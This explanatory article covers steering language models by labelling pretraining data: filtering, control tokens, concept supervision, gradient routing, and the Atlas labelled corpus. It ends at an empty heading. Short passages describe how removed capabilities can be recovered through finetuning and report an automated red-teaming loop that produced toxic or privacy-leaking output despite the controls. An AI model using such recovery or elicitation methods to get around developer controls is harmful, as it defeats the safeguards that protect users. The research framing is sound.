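# Controlling language models with concept labels on their training data

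## Concept labels and the four ways they act on training

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it learns most of what it can do from a very large collection of documents called its training corpus. A concept label marks all or part of one of those documents as having a named topic, tone, source or quality. For example, a label might mark a paragraph as medical, a comment as toxic or a page as coming from Wikipedia. Ordinary training ignores these labels. Developers can use them to influence what the model learns from each kind of text during training, and some designs also give them a way to control the finished model. Developers more commonly train on nearly everything and restrain the model afterwards.

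### Next-token prediction

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position a standard model takes all the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss measures how badly it did on the token that actually came. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

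$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^i$ is the token at position $i$, $x^{<i}$ is everything before it, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 at that position; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. The training procedure works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. (Some models learn by filling in hidden tokens instead, with a loss of much the same form.) Nothing in the formula separates an insult from a recipe. If the corpus contains insults, the model lowers its loss by getting good at predicting them.

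Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model does this over the whole corpus. Post-training is everything a developer does afterwards to turn the model into an assistant, such as finetuning (further training) on example answers. Post-training is much smaller. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places today's work on alignment and control in the final 1% of training tokens, or later still, when the model is already in use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining instils capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training mostly draws them out in a usable form. On that view, a model that has learned to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and a clever prompt or a little finetuning can bring it out. This is why there is interest in acting on pretraining itself. Rathi and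 Radford concede, however, that removing data during pretraining is a crude method, and that post-training has the advantage of working with what the model already represents.

### What a label marks, and where it comes from

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a coherent unit of meaning that a person with the right expertise and enough context can recognise in a text. Concepts can be broad themes such as politics, narrow ones such as a particular technique for training neural networks, or features of style such as sarcasm.

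A label can cover a whole document, a passage or a single token. Documents are the easiest to label, but they mix topics. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose English training documents occasionally quoted a little French. Its developers could still elicit basic French from it. Labelling each of those documents "English" would have been accurate but would not have identified the French. Passages are a compromise. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, label single sentences or lines of code, while Madsen and colleagues label chunks of about 150 tokens in web text and 256 in mathematics and code. A passage label doesn't show which words in the passage express the concept. Token labels do, but they are harder to make because the labeller has to read the text on both sides of a word to tell, for example,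 whether "virus" is medical or about computer security.

The labels themselves come from several places:

- Metadata, such as the web address or forum a document came from. These labels cost almost nothing, but they cover only what the source happens to record.
- Classifiers and fixed rules. Korbak and colleagues took toxicity scores from Detoxify, a small classifier for toxic comments, and used a style checker to find badly formatted Python. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, went simpler in one experiment and labelled every children's story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands.
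- Language models that read a passage and write down what it is about and how it is written. Madsen and colleagues had one label a sample of their corpus, then trained a much smaller model on the results to label the rest.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need more explanation.

An SAE works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many concepts at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the remedy. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of activations at one token. The SAE's encoder rewrites $\mathbf{x}$ as a list $\mathbf{z}$ that can be much longer but consists almost entirely of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from $\mathbf{z}$. Training minimises

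$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common variant keeps only the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The method assumes that a corpus contains many concepts but any one piece of text contains only a few. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a number called a feature. To label a feature with a concept, researchers show a language model texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. They can then check the description by having a model look for the concept in other texts and comparing its answers with the feature's values. Descriptions produced this way include "Byzantine Empire" and "two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable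 Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, stressed that it needs no labelled data and far less compute than training the original model.

SAEs are not especially good detectors, however. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in which a classifier built on SAE features did not beat one built directly on the model's activations. They suggest this is because a reconstruction holds less information than the original. But an SAE does give a labeller a ready-made list of thousands of candidate concepts, so Rathi and Radford used SAE features to label a sample of medical tokens. They then used that sample to train a less compute-intensive classifier, which labelled the full corpus.

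### Label errors

Labels from any of these sources can mark text that lacks the concept or miss text that has it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 100 of them medical, and a classifier labels 120 as medical, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, so a quarter of its labels are wrong. Its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, so ten medical documents carry no label. A developer who deletes every labelled document loses 30 non-medical ones and leaves ten medical ones in. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.82. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a text gets the label. Lowering the threshold catches more medical text but usually labels more non-medical text too.

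Rathi and Radford's best token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on its test set, but it disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels were themselves noisy because they came from the SAE procedure. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random to imitate a worse classifier, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective. To compensate, they set the threshold low and remove more text than necessary. With enough compute, this suppresses medical ability while the model relearns other subjects from the remaining text, although it also somewhat reduces performance overall.

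Precision can be hard even to measure. Madsen and colleagues label the concepts found in a chunk, but a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent, so a correct new label counts as a mistake if the reference set lacks it. They therefore rely on relevance ratings from a language model, checked against human ratings on small samples.

### Four uses of a label

Filtering leaves labelled text out of the loss:

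$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = -\sum_i (1-c_i)\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

with $c_i = 1$ on labelled tokens and 0 elsewhere. When labels cover whole documents, this amounts to throwing the documents away. With token labels there is a choice. Rathi and Radford compare loss masking, in which the model still reads the labelled tokens as context but gets no training in predicting them, with removal, which also replaces them with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still form some representation of the tokens it reads. Removal prevents that and leaves holes in the context.

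Conditioning keeps all the text and gives the model the label as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}, c).$$

The simplest way to supply $c$ is a control token, a special symbol placed before the text it describes. Since the label helps predict what follows, the model learns to rely on it, and users can later choose the label themselves.

Concept supervision makes the model predict the label itself:

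$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \mathcal{L} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\hat c, c).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the model's estimate of which concepts are present, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to errors in that estimate. Prediction alone would give little control because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a concept can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to choose words. They therefore build the output from the estimates. Each candidate token's score is the sum of one contribution per concept plus a remainder, so turning a concept down changes the score by a known amount. This can go wrong if the remainder determines most of the score, or if a variable named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender (their example).

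Routing leaves the loss alone and restricts which parameters it may change. In simplified form, for a parameter $\theta_j$ and step size $\eta$,

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(c)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $m_j(c)$ is 1 if text with label $c$ may update that parameter and 0 if it may not. With every $m_j$ at 1 this is ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues apply the mask only to the updates, and the whole network still takes part in predicting every text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also switch parts of the network on and off during prediction, so that a small virology module is active on virology papers and mostly idle otherwise. After training the developer disables the module, and the capability should go with it.

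Researchers often use filtering and routing to remove a capability. They call what the model should lack the forget set and what it should keep the retain set, and they use the same names for the text that teaches each. Rathi and Radford put medicine in the forget set and biology, which they chose for its closeness to medicine, in the retain set. Roland and colleagues let the division vary by user, though every model keeps a general core. Of the capabilities beyond that core, those a given deployment should have form its retain set, and the rest form its forget set. For example, virology can be in the forget set for the public and in the retain set for a vaccine laboratory.

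Cloud and colleagues argue that routing may work better than simply deleting the labelled text, because labels rarely cover everything relevant and filtering lets the model learn from whatever they missed. With routing, once a region of the network has specialised in a topic, related unlabelled text tends to use that region too, an effect they call absorption. In one test, they routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension and afterwards found Oregon, Texas and Sacramento closely associated with the same dimension. This suggests, but does not establish, that absorption would work for dangerous capabilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives more direct support: a variant of routing balanced forgetting and retaining better than filtering did, both on a bilingual corpus and in removing biology from Wikipedia, though it was somewhat less compute-efficient.

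### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A certain insult has a probability of 0.20 as the next word in harsh text and 0.01 in civil text. The conversation so far suggests harsh text with probability 0.3. An ordinary model has to infer the kind of text from the context, and Castillo and colleagues show that its prediction is then an average weighted by that inference:

$$p(\text{insult}) = 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.067.$$

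Whoever writes the context controls the weights. For example, a few more harsh sentences might raise the weight on "harsh" from 0.3 to 0.9, which would raise the insult's probability to 0.181. In the ideal case, the four uses of a "harsh" or "civil" label change the insult's original probability as follows.

| Training | Probability of the insult | Harsh text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.067 | Learned, and the context brings it out |
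| Filtering out harsh text | about 0.01 | Not learned |
| Conditioning | 0.01 with the label "civil", 0.20 with "harsh" | Learned, and the label selects it |
| Concept supervision | 0.067 by default, about 0.01 with "harsh" turned off | Learned, and tied to a named variable |
| Routing | 0.067 with the harsh module on, about 0.01 with it off | Learned, in a part that can be deleted |

The filtered model and the model conditioned on "civil" get the same number for different reasons. The filtered model has no harsh mode, which is an advantage if the developer fears that someone will look for one. It has also seen less abusive text to draw on when a user asks whether a message is abusive. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models that saw less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Korbak and colleagues argue more generally for keeping such text, so that the model can learn from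 it without imitating it. But the conditioned model will write harsh text for anyone who can set the label.

Real models do worse than the table shows. A conditioned model still uses the context, and a strong enough context may override the label. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice unrelated passages together in training, so that the label predicts what follows better than the context does. Label errors also weaken both filtering and conditioning, and by the same amount, since both use the same labels. Suppose 100 training texts begin like this conversation, 30 of them are harsh, and the labels miss three of those 30. The 73 texts labeled civil then include three harsh ones, which raises the insult's probability in "civil" text from 0.01 to about 0.018.

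### Judging a method of control

A developer choosing among these methods first needs to know two things about each one. The first is how far it moves the model's output, or how completely it removes a capability. The second is whether it works better than training an ordinary model and then steering it with prompts, finetuning or adjustments to its activations.

Roland and colleagues measure the reduction in capability with a compute ratio, because differences in loss are a poor guide to it. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a small difference can represent a lot of training. To calculate the ratio, they find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss as the controlled model, and divide the compute used up to that point by the compute of the full run. A ratio of 0.9 on general text means the controlled model is as good as the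 ordinary one was after 90% of its training compute. On the forget set, the ideal ratio is 0.

A control should also withstand attempts to recover the capability it removed. An attacker can use adversarial prompts, and anyone with the model's parameters can finetune it on the missing material. In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues finetune on 512 sequences from the forget domain, about half a million tokens, and then measure the compute ratio again. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data or compute would partly restore the capability, even in a model that never saw the filtered text.

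Finally, the four methods differ in whether the control can be changed after training. Filtering fixes the choice in advance, so giving several groups of users different capabilities takes a separate training run for each group, although Rathi and Radford find that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently. Routing can produce all those versions in one run. Conditioning and concept supervision allow the control to be changed while the model is in use, but only for labels that existed during pretraining. Castillo and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of small label sets, because a developer who later needs a control for an unlabelled concept has to start from scratch.

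## The Atlas corpus and its 33,000 concept labels

Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable, wanted concept labels for a whole pretraining corpus so that it could train Steerling-8B, a model that predicts text through labelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues at the company found no suitable existing list of concepts. One dictionary took its 40,000 entries from frequent words, so it left out ideas that take several sentences to express. SAE features may not match anything a person would recognise, and lists made for tasks such as sentiment analysis are too narrow. The company therefore built Atlas, a pipeline that derives concepts from a sample of the corpus and then labels the rest, about 1.5 trillion tokens in all.

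### From documents to tags

The sample holds 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program splits each document into sentences and joins consecutive sentences into chunks until each chunk reaches 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code, where a single idea tends to take more text. This produced 44 million chunks.

Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then read each chunk and wrote tags, which are short free-form words or phrases. It entered them in a form with four to six fields, which depend on the kind of text. The form for web text has fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details, while the form for code has fields such as programming language and design pattern. Each chunk received 10 to 15 tags on average. Madsen and colleagues chose this model largely because it reliably followed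 the form's format. With 44 million chunks, even a 1% error rate would have produced about 440,000 malformed answers.

In one example, a web page about Pokémon is split into two chunks. The first explains how a game raises the odds of meeting a rare "Shiny" creature as the player's streak grows. Its tags include "video-games" and "shiny-mechanics" for topic, "how-to" for purpose and "technical" for tone. The second retells an episode of the animated series in which the characters go fishing, and its tags include "anime", "storytelling" and "lighthearted". The document label "Pokémon" would fit both chunks, so a developer who wanted explanations of game mechanics but no plot summaries would need the chunk labels to separate them.

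### From tags to concepts

Mistral wrote about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many of these meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The team turned each distinct tag into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places tags with similar meanings close together, and sorted the embeddings into 80,000 clusters. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence from 1 to 10, based on tags taken from its centre, from its edge and at random. The team dropped about 17,000 clusters that scored too low. Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description. The team merged concepts whose names and descriptions were nearly the same, in two or three passes, which reduced the number of concepts from about 62,000 to just over 33,000.

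Some detail is lost when tags are turned into concepts. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), the company's first account of the pipeline, gives an example in which the tag "goddess-suitors" on a passage of Mesopotamian myth becomes the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", which leaves out the suitors.

The team added short fixed lists to the clustered concepts, with about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732 labels. Technical subjects are heavily represented. When Madsen and colleagues sorted the labels using the Library of Congress's classification for books, 38% fell under science and 15% under technology.

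### Labelling the rest, and what a missing label means

The 44 million tagged chunks are about 0.4% of the 11 billion in the full corpus. Running a 24-billion-parameter model over everything would have taken far more compute, so the team trained an annotator with an encoder of about 0.6 billion parameters. The annotator turns each chunk into an embedding and compares it with an embedding for each content concept. Concepts that score above a threshold become labels, up to a maximum number per chunk.

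The annotator learned from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, but a missing tag doesn't mean the concept is absent. Mistral wrote a dozen or so tags for each chunk without checking the rest of the 33,000 concepts, so a chunk about hospital funding might mention vaccines without getting a tag for them. If training counted every missing label as a "no", the annotator would learn to reject concepts that are present. Madsen and colleagues therefore count assigned labels as "yes" and treat all the others as unknown. An extra term in the loss discourages the annotator from being too confident about the unknowns.

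Missing labels matter a lot for filtering, because a developer who deletes every chunk labelled "virology" still keeps whatever virology the labels missed. The cap on labels per chunk adds to the misses. The list is also so fine-grained that a subject like virology is spread over many neighbouring concepts, and a filter on one name lets through chunks labelled only with the others. A developer who needed to remove the whole subject would have to measure recall separately, for instance by having experts read a random sample of the unlabelled chunks. Missing labels are probably less of a problem for concept supervision, which mainly needs enough correct examples of each concept.

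### Relevance ratings

Guide Labs built Atlas, trains its own model on the labels and ran the checks on their quality, so the figures below come only from the company. A language model rated how relevant a label was to its chunk from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or more, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present, counted as a success.

| Labels rated | Number of ratings | Mean rating | Reaching 2 or more |
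|---|---|---|---|
| Tags written by Mistral | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% of ratings |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% of ratings |
| The annotator's labels on chunks held out of its training | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% of chunk averages |

The last row matters most, because the annotator labelled nearly all of the corpus. Its labels are noticeably weaker than the ones it learned from. The 95.5% isn't comparable with the two percentages above it, because it is the share of chunks whose average label score passed. A chunk whose four labels scored 4, 3, 1 and 1 would average 2.25 and pass, even though half of its labels failed. Monson and colleagues earlier reported a success rate of about 97% for the annotator, but they measured it on the chunks used in training.

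The threshold of 2 is deliberately permissive because Madsen and colleagues wanted to catch minor details as well as main topics. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in filtering, a "successful" label may be attached to a chunk that barely relates to the concept, and deleting the chunk would remove mostly unrelated text.

Human annotators rated samples of 50 chunks from the first two stages and gave scores roughly 0.4 points higher than the judge's. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores are, if anything, conservative. The annotators could also have been lenient, and the samples are too small to settle which explanation is right. Neither set of ratings measures recall, because the annotators and the judge saw only the labels that a chunk had received.

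### The human study of concept names

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that has no real meaning, and another language model may then approve the name. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues ran a study with people in two phases. The evidence for each concept was a list of words that are unusually common in its chunks, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

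where $P(w \mid c)$ is how frequent the word $w$ is in chunks with concept $c$ and $P(w)$ is how frequent it is overall. A word that is 40 times as common in the concept's chunks as in the corpus has a lift of 40.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts spread across the branches of the library classification. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well it formed a recognisable concept. The mean rating was 3.52. Annotators rated the list 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses, gave it a 3 in 27%, and called it incoherent or noisy in 17%.

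The second phase covered 34 concepts. Eight annotators rated how well candidate names fitted each word list: the Atlas name, two names that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors. One distractor was the name of a neighbouring concept in the classification, and the other was the name of a concept with a similar embedding. Annotators did not know where the names came from and did not rate any they had written themselves. Atlas names averaged 3.98 and human names 3.50, compared with 2.72 and 2.08 for the distractors. In paired comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one with probability 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66).

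This is decent evidence that the names are meaningful and not just fluent, at least for the concepts tested. But 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues call the study a pilot that doesn't certify every concept. The study also tests each name against a word list, so it doesn't show whether the concept was assigned to the right chunks. The relevance ratings are the only evidence on that.

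### FineWeb Atlas

In March 2026 the company published FineWeb Atlas, a smaller labelled corpus that anyone can download. It covers 10.18 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for educational value (Monson, 2026, *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*). A revised pipeline cut 14.9 million documents into 95.5 million chunks and produced a new library of 16,790 concepts. Of these, 12,786 describe content, 587 tone and 31 the type of document. The rest name specific people, places, organisations and texts, a kind of label that the original Atlas lacked.

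Each chunk has 14.73 labels on average, and nearly half of all assignments are for tone. Many tone labels are too common to be useful. For example, "matter-of-fact" is on 83.58% of chunks, so removing every chunk with that label would leave about a sixth of the corpus.

The company's dataset card, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)*, describes the dataset's files. One lists the text and labels of every chunk, with its position in the original document, so a user can cut a passage and keep the rest of the page. Another is a reverse index with 1.4 billion rows that maps each concept to all the chunks labelled with it. A third gives the number of chunks that have both labels for any pair of concepts. "Christianity" and "Religion", for example, appear together on about 2.2 million. An auditor could use this table to see how often a country's label appears with a label for hostile tone, without reading any of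 the text. The table can also help with the problem of neighbouring concepts, because someone filtering out a subject can look up which other labels tend to accompany the obvious one.

According to the card, the labels are machine-generated and noisy, especially for rarer concepts. This is a problem for anyone studying a narrow, dangerous topic, which is likely to be rare in web text. Monson calls the quality ratings a lower bound because later steps removed the worst concepts, but has no robust measure of how much those steps helped. Monson also proposes using the labels to choose a model's training data, for example by including more physics and less celebrity gossip, but the post reports no model trained that way. Monson and colleagues also list auditing and detecting contamination (test questions that have leaked into training data) among the uses of Atlas, but so far these are the company's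 claims.

### Corpora with broader labels

Two other projects have tested whether selecting data by label improves a model. Both use far fewer categories than Atlas and label whole documents.

| Corpus | Tokens | Labels | Unit | Model that applied them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1.5 trillion | 33,732 | Chunk | About 0.6 billion parameters |
| FineWeb Atlas | 10.18 billion | 16,790 | Chunk | A trained annotator |
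| WebOrganizer | 200 billion | 24 topics, 24 formats | Document | 0.14 billion parameters |
| Essential-Web | 24 trillion | 12 categories, each with its own set of labels | Document | 0.5 billion parameters |

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which gives every web page one topic, such as "Health", and one format, such as "Tutorial". They wrote the categories by hand, used a very large language model to label about 100,000 pages, and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format.

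Wettig and colleagues looked for a good mix of categories by training 512 tiny models on different mixes and fitting a regression that predicts performance on two question-answering benchmarks from the mix. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The average score over nine tasks rose from 51.6% with the original corpus to 54.6% with topics and formats rebalanced. Adding the rebalancing to an existing filter for educational quality raised the average from 54.2% to 56.2%. Only part of the gain came from having human-readable names, since rebalancing 24 unnamed clusters gave 53.2%, against 53.7% for topics alone and 53.4% for formats alone. The clusters mostly tracked topic and missed format, so the labels helped by adding a second dimension to select on. Wettig and colleagues caution that they don't know how well the best mix carries over to larger models.

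*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, labels 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories, including subject matter at three levels of detail, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 chips. Anyone can now use the labels to assemble a specialised dataset with a short database query. To test such datasets, Essential AI trained 2.3-billion-parameter models on 320 billion tokens of either general text or a mix of text and code, then on 80 billion tokens of selected text. On grade-school maths problems, a model that finished on general web text scored 4.8%, one that finished on text selected by label scored 21.3%, and one that finished on a dataset from a purpose-built maths pipeline scored 26.4%.

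On medical exam questions, models trained on text that Essential AI selected by label alone did no better than models trained on general web text that had passed a quality classifier (29.5% against 31.0%, within the margin of error). Using the label filter and the quality classifier together raised the score to 39.2%.

Essential AI also measured recall, which the relevance ratings for Atlas do not measure. It took pages from 42 web addresses that people had judged to be at least 90% mathematical, and found that selecting pages labeled "Mathematics" kept 98.0% of them and only 0.5% of the crawl. Those labels came from the larger model used to train the final classifier, though Essential AI reports that the classifier's recall is within 1% of the larger model's. This result is reassuring for collecting mathematics but less so for removing a subject, because the test pages came from sites devoted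 to the subject, and document labels can still miss passing mentions like the French in GPT-2's training data.

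## Tags that mark text as good or harmful

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested a method with just two concept labels, one control token for good text and one for bad. In this method, called conditional training, users have the trained model generate text that follows the "good" token.

Control tokens date back at least to *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on text with codes placed in front of it. The model had around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Each corpus in the training data had its own code, which came before every example from that corpus (*RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020). *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a source label of this kind, Wikipedia's web address, can also make output less toxic. Korbak and colleagues labelled quality directly. They labelled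 every sentence, which worked substantially better than putting one token at the start of a document.

### Conditional training step by step

A scoring program first rates every segment of the corpus, which is a sentence in prose and a line in code. Segments that reach a threshold get the "good" token in front of them and the others get the "bad" token. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th segment of a document and $c_i$ is its token, the model minimises

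$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \Big[\log p_\theta(c_i \mid c_{<i}, s_{<i}) + \log p_\theta(s_i \mid c_{\le i}, s_{<i})\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to predict the next tag from the text so far, and the second trains it to write a segment that fits its tag. Because of the first term, the model also becomes a rough detector of bad text. Korbak and colleagues did not use this ability, but a later method depends on it.

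They left about 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability while barely reducing control. To generate prose, they started the model with the "good" tag and then set the probability of both tags to zero. Otherwise, a model that has learned to expect a tag before every sentence could produce "bad" and continue with text to match.

Bayes' rule describes what the "good" token should do in the ideal case:

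$$p(s \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(\text{good})}.$$

Suppose an ordinary model writes a certain sentence with probability 0.001, the sentence has a 2% chance of counting as good, and 90% of all sentences are good. After the "good" token, the sentence's probability falls to 0.02 × 0.001 / 0.9, or about 0.00002. Sentences certain to count as good become slightly more likely but keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that alignment in general can be understood this way, as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want.

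### Filtering, unlikelihood and reward weighting

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways to use the same scores. One of them, filtering, drops every document whose average score is too low and repeats the remaining documents until the model has trained on the planned number of tokens. A strict filter can remove most of a corpus. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), removing web documents with a toxicity score above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, while lowering the threshold to 0.05 left 22%.

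Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments but reverses the lesson. On good segments it uses the ordinary loss. For each token $x_j$ in a bad segment it adds the penalty

$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\big),$$

which grows as the model becomes more confident in that token. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An obvious problem is that most words in an insulting sentence are ordinary words, and the penalty pushes their probabilities down too.

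The last two methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the segment's score and $\beta$ controls how much the score matters, so the model learns more from better segments. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts from $R$ the score the model predicts from the context, so a segment gets extra weight when it scores higher than predicted.

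### Results on small models

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. These models were small even for 2023, since GPT-3, released three years earlier, had 175 billion parameters. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python that follows the language's official style guide. To measure toxicity, they drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged Detoxify's estimates of the probability that each sample was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. The average for conditional training was still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered it further.

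Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, and on Python style it did better than conditional training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the filter removed whole documents while the tags applied to single sentences. A filter that removed only the bad sentences might have kept more useful text.

To see what each method did to general ability, the team finetuned the prose models on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE.

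| Training | What happens to bad text | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Learned like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | Learned after a "bad" token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Left out, by document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Made less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | Given less weight if worse than expected | 66.0 | 72.7 |
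| Reward-weighted | Given less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The differences between ordinary and conditional training are about as large as the variation between repeated finetuning runs, so conditional training loses almost no capability on these tasks. It did worse than ordinary training on code, however, as measured by HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Only filtering matched ordinary training there, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Yet filtering reduced capability on code more than any other method when measured by how closely a model's predictions match those of a much stronger model. With models this small, it is hard to say which measure to trust.

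A weakness in all the control results is that Detoxify scored both the training text and the finished model's output. If it misses some kind of insult, training text containing that insult gets a "good" label, and the evaluation misses the insult too.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts intended to draw out bad text from the trained models. They kept the most effective prompts as examples for the next round and repeated this ten times. On toxicity and personal information, the average score over all the prompts was up to ten times lower for conditional training than for ordinary training, but scores rose in every round with no sign of levelling off. The highest score from any single prompt was lower with conditional training for toxicity (0.16 against 0.96), but higher for personal information (0.058 against 0.036) and Python style (0.71 against 0.41). So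 a "good" token at the start makes bad text rarer, but a strong enough prompt can still produce it.

### Adding the tags only in finetuning

In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, tagging only the last part of the training data was less effective than tagging all of it, though it would save a developer work. They took one ordinary model halfway through training and another after 90% of it, then trained them with tags on the remaining 1.6 billion and 330 million tokens, keeping the data in the same order as in the full run. Neither model matched the one trained with tags throughout on any of the three tasks, and the gap was clear on personal information and toxicity. The personal-information score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags on the last half, and 0.0023 with tags on the last tenth. It took ten rounds of attack to bring the model with tags throughout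 to the personal-information score that a finetuned model reached after one.

Even the shorter finetuning run was long by usual standards, since it used 10% of the training tokens and the typical examples the team cites used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But adding two new tokens to a trained model disrupted it, and both control and capability dropped noticeably during the first 100 million tokens of finetuning. That is almost a third of the shorter run, so part of its disadvantage may come from adding the new tokens late rather than from anything the model had already learned.

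The experiment also provides little evidence about how conditional training compares with the post-training that assistants now receive. The team tried reinforcement learning from feedback but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised finetuning. The experiment does show that, with this method and at this size, tagging more of the training text works better.

### Tags in larger models

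In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea at Nvidia on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored samples of 2,000 tokens for toxicity. They placed a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most samples that scored below 0.1, and a corresponding sentence for toxic text before most that scored 0.5 or above. They left the samples in between, about 61% of the corpus, unlabelled.

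They gave each model roughly 100,000 opening phrases and generated 25 continuations of each. Their main measure was the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic. With the "non-toxic" instruction in front of the prompt, this chance was about 61% lower than for an ordinary model, and it went as low as 0.14. Replacing training samples that had toxicity scores of 0.5 or higher with non-toxic ones lowered it by 17%. Accuracy on five general benchmarks held steady, and the models trained with instructions were slightly better at detecting offensive text. Most of the improvement depended on including the instruction in the prompt. Without it, the reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller, as one would expect if the model can still write both kinds of text.

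Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, a large commercial model released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good and note that only a fraction of the pretraining data had the tokens, which suggests that developers don't need to tag every sentence. However, *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews how other developers prepared theirs, found that Google gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a major developer considered the approach practical, but it provides no usable estimate of how well the approach works.

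### Safety Pretraining

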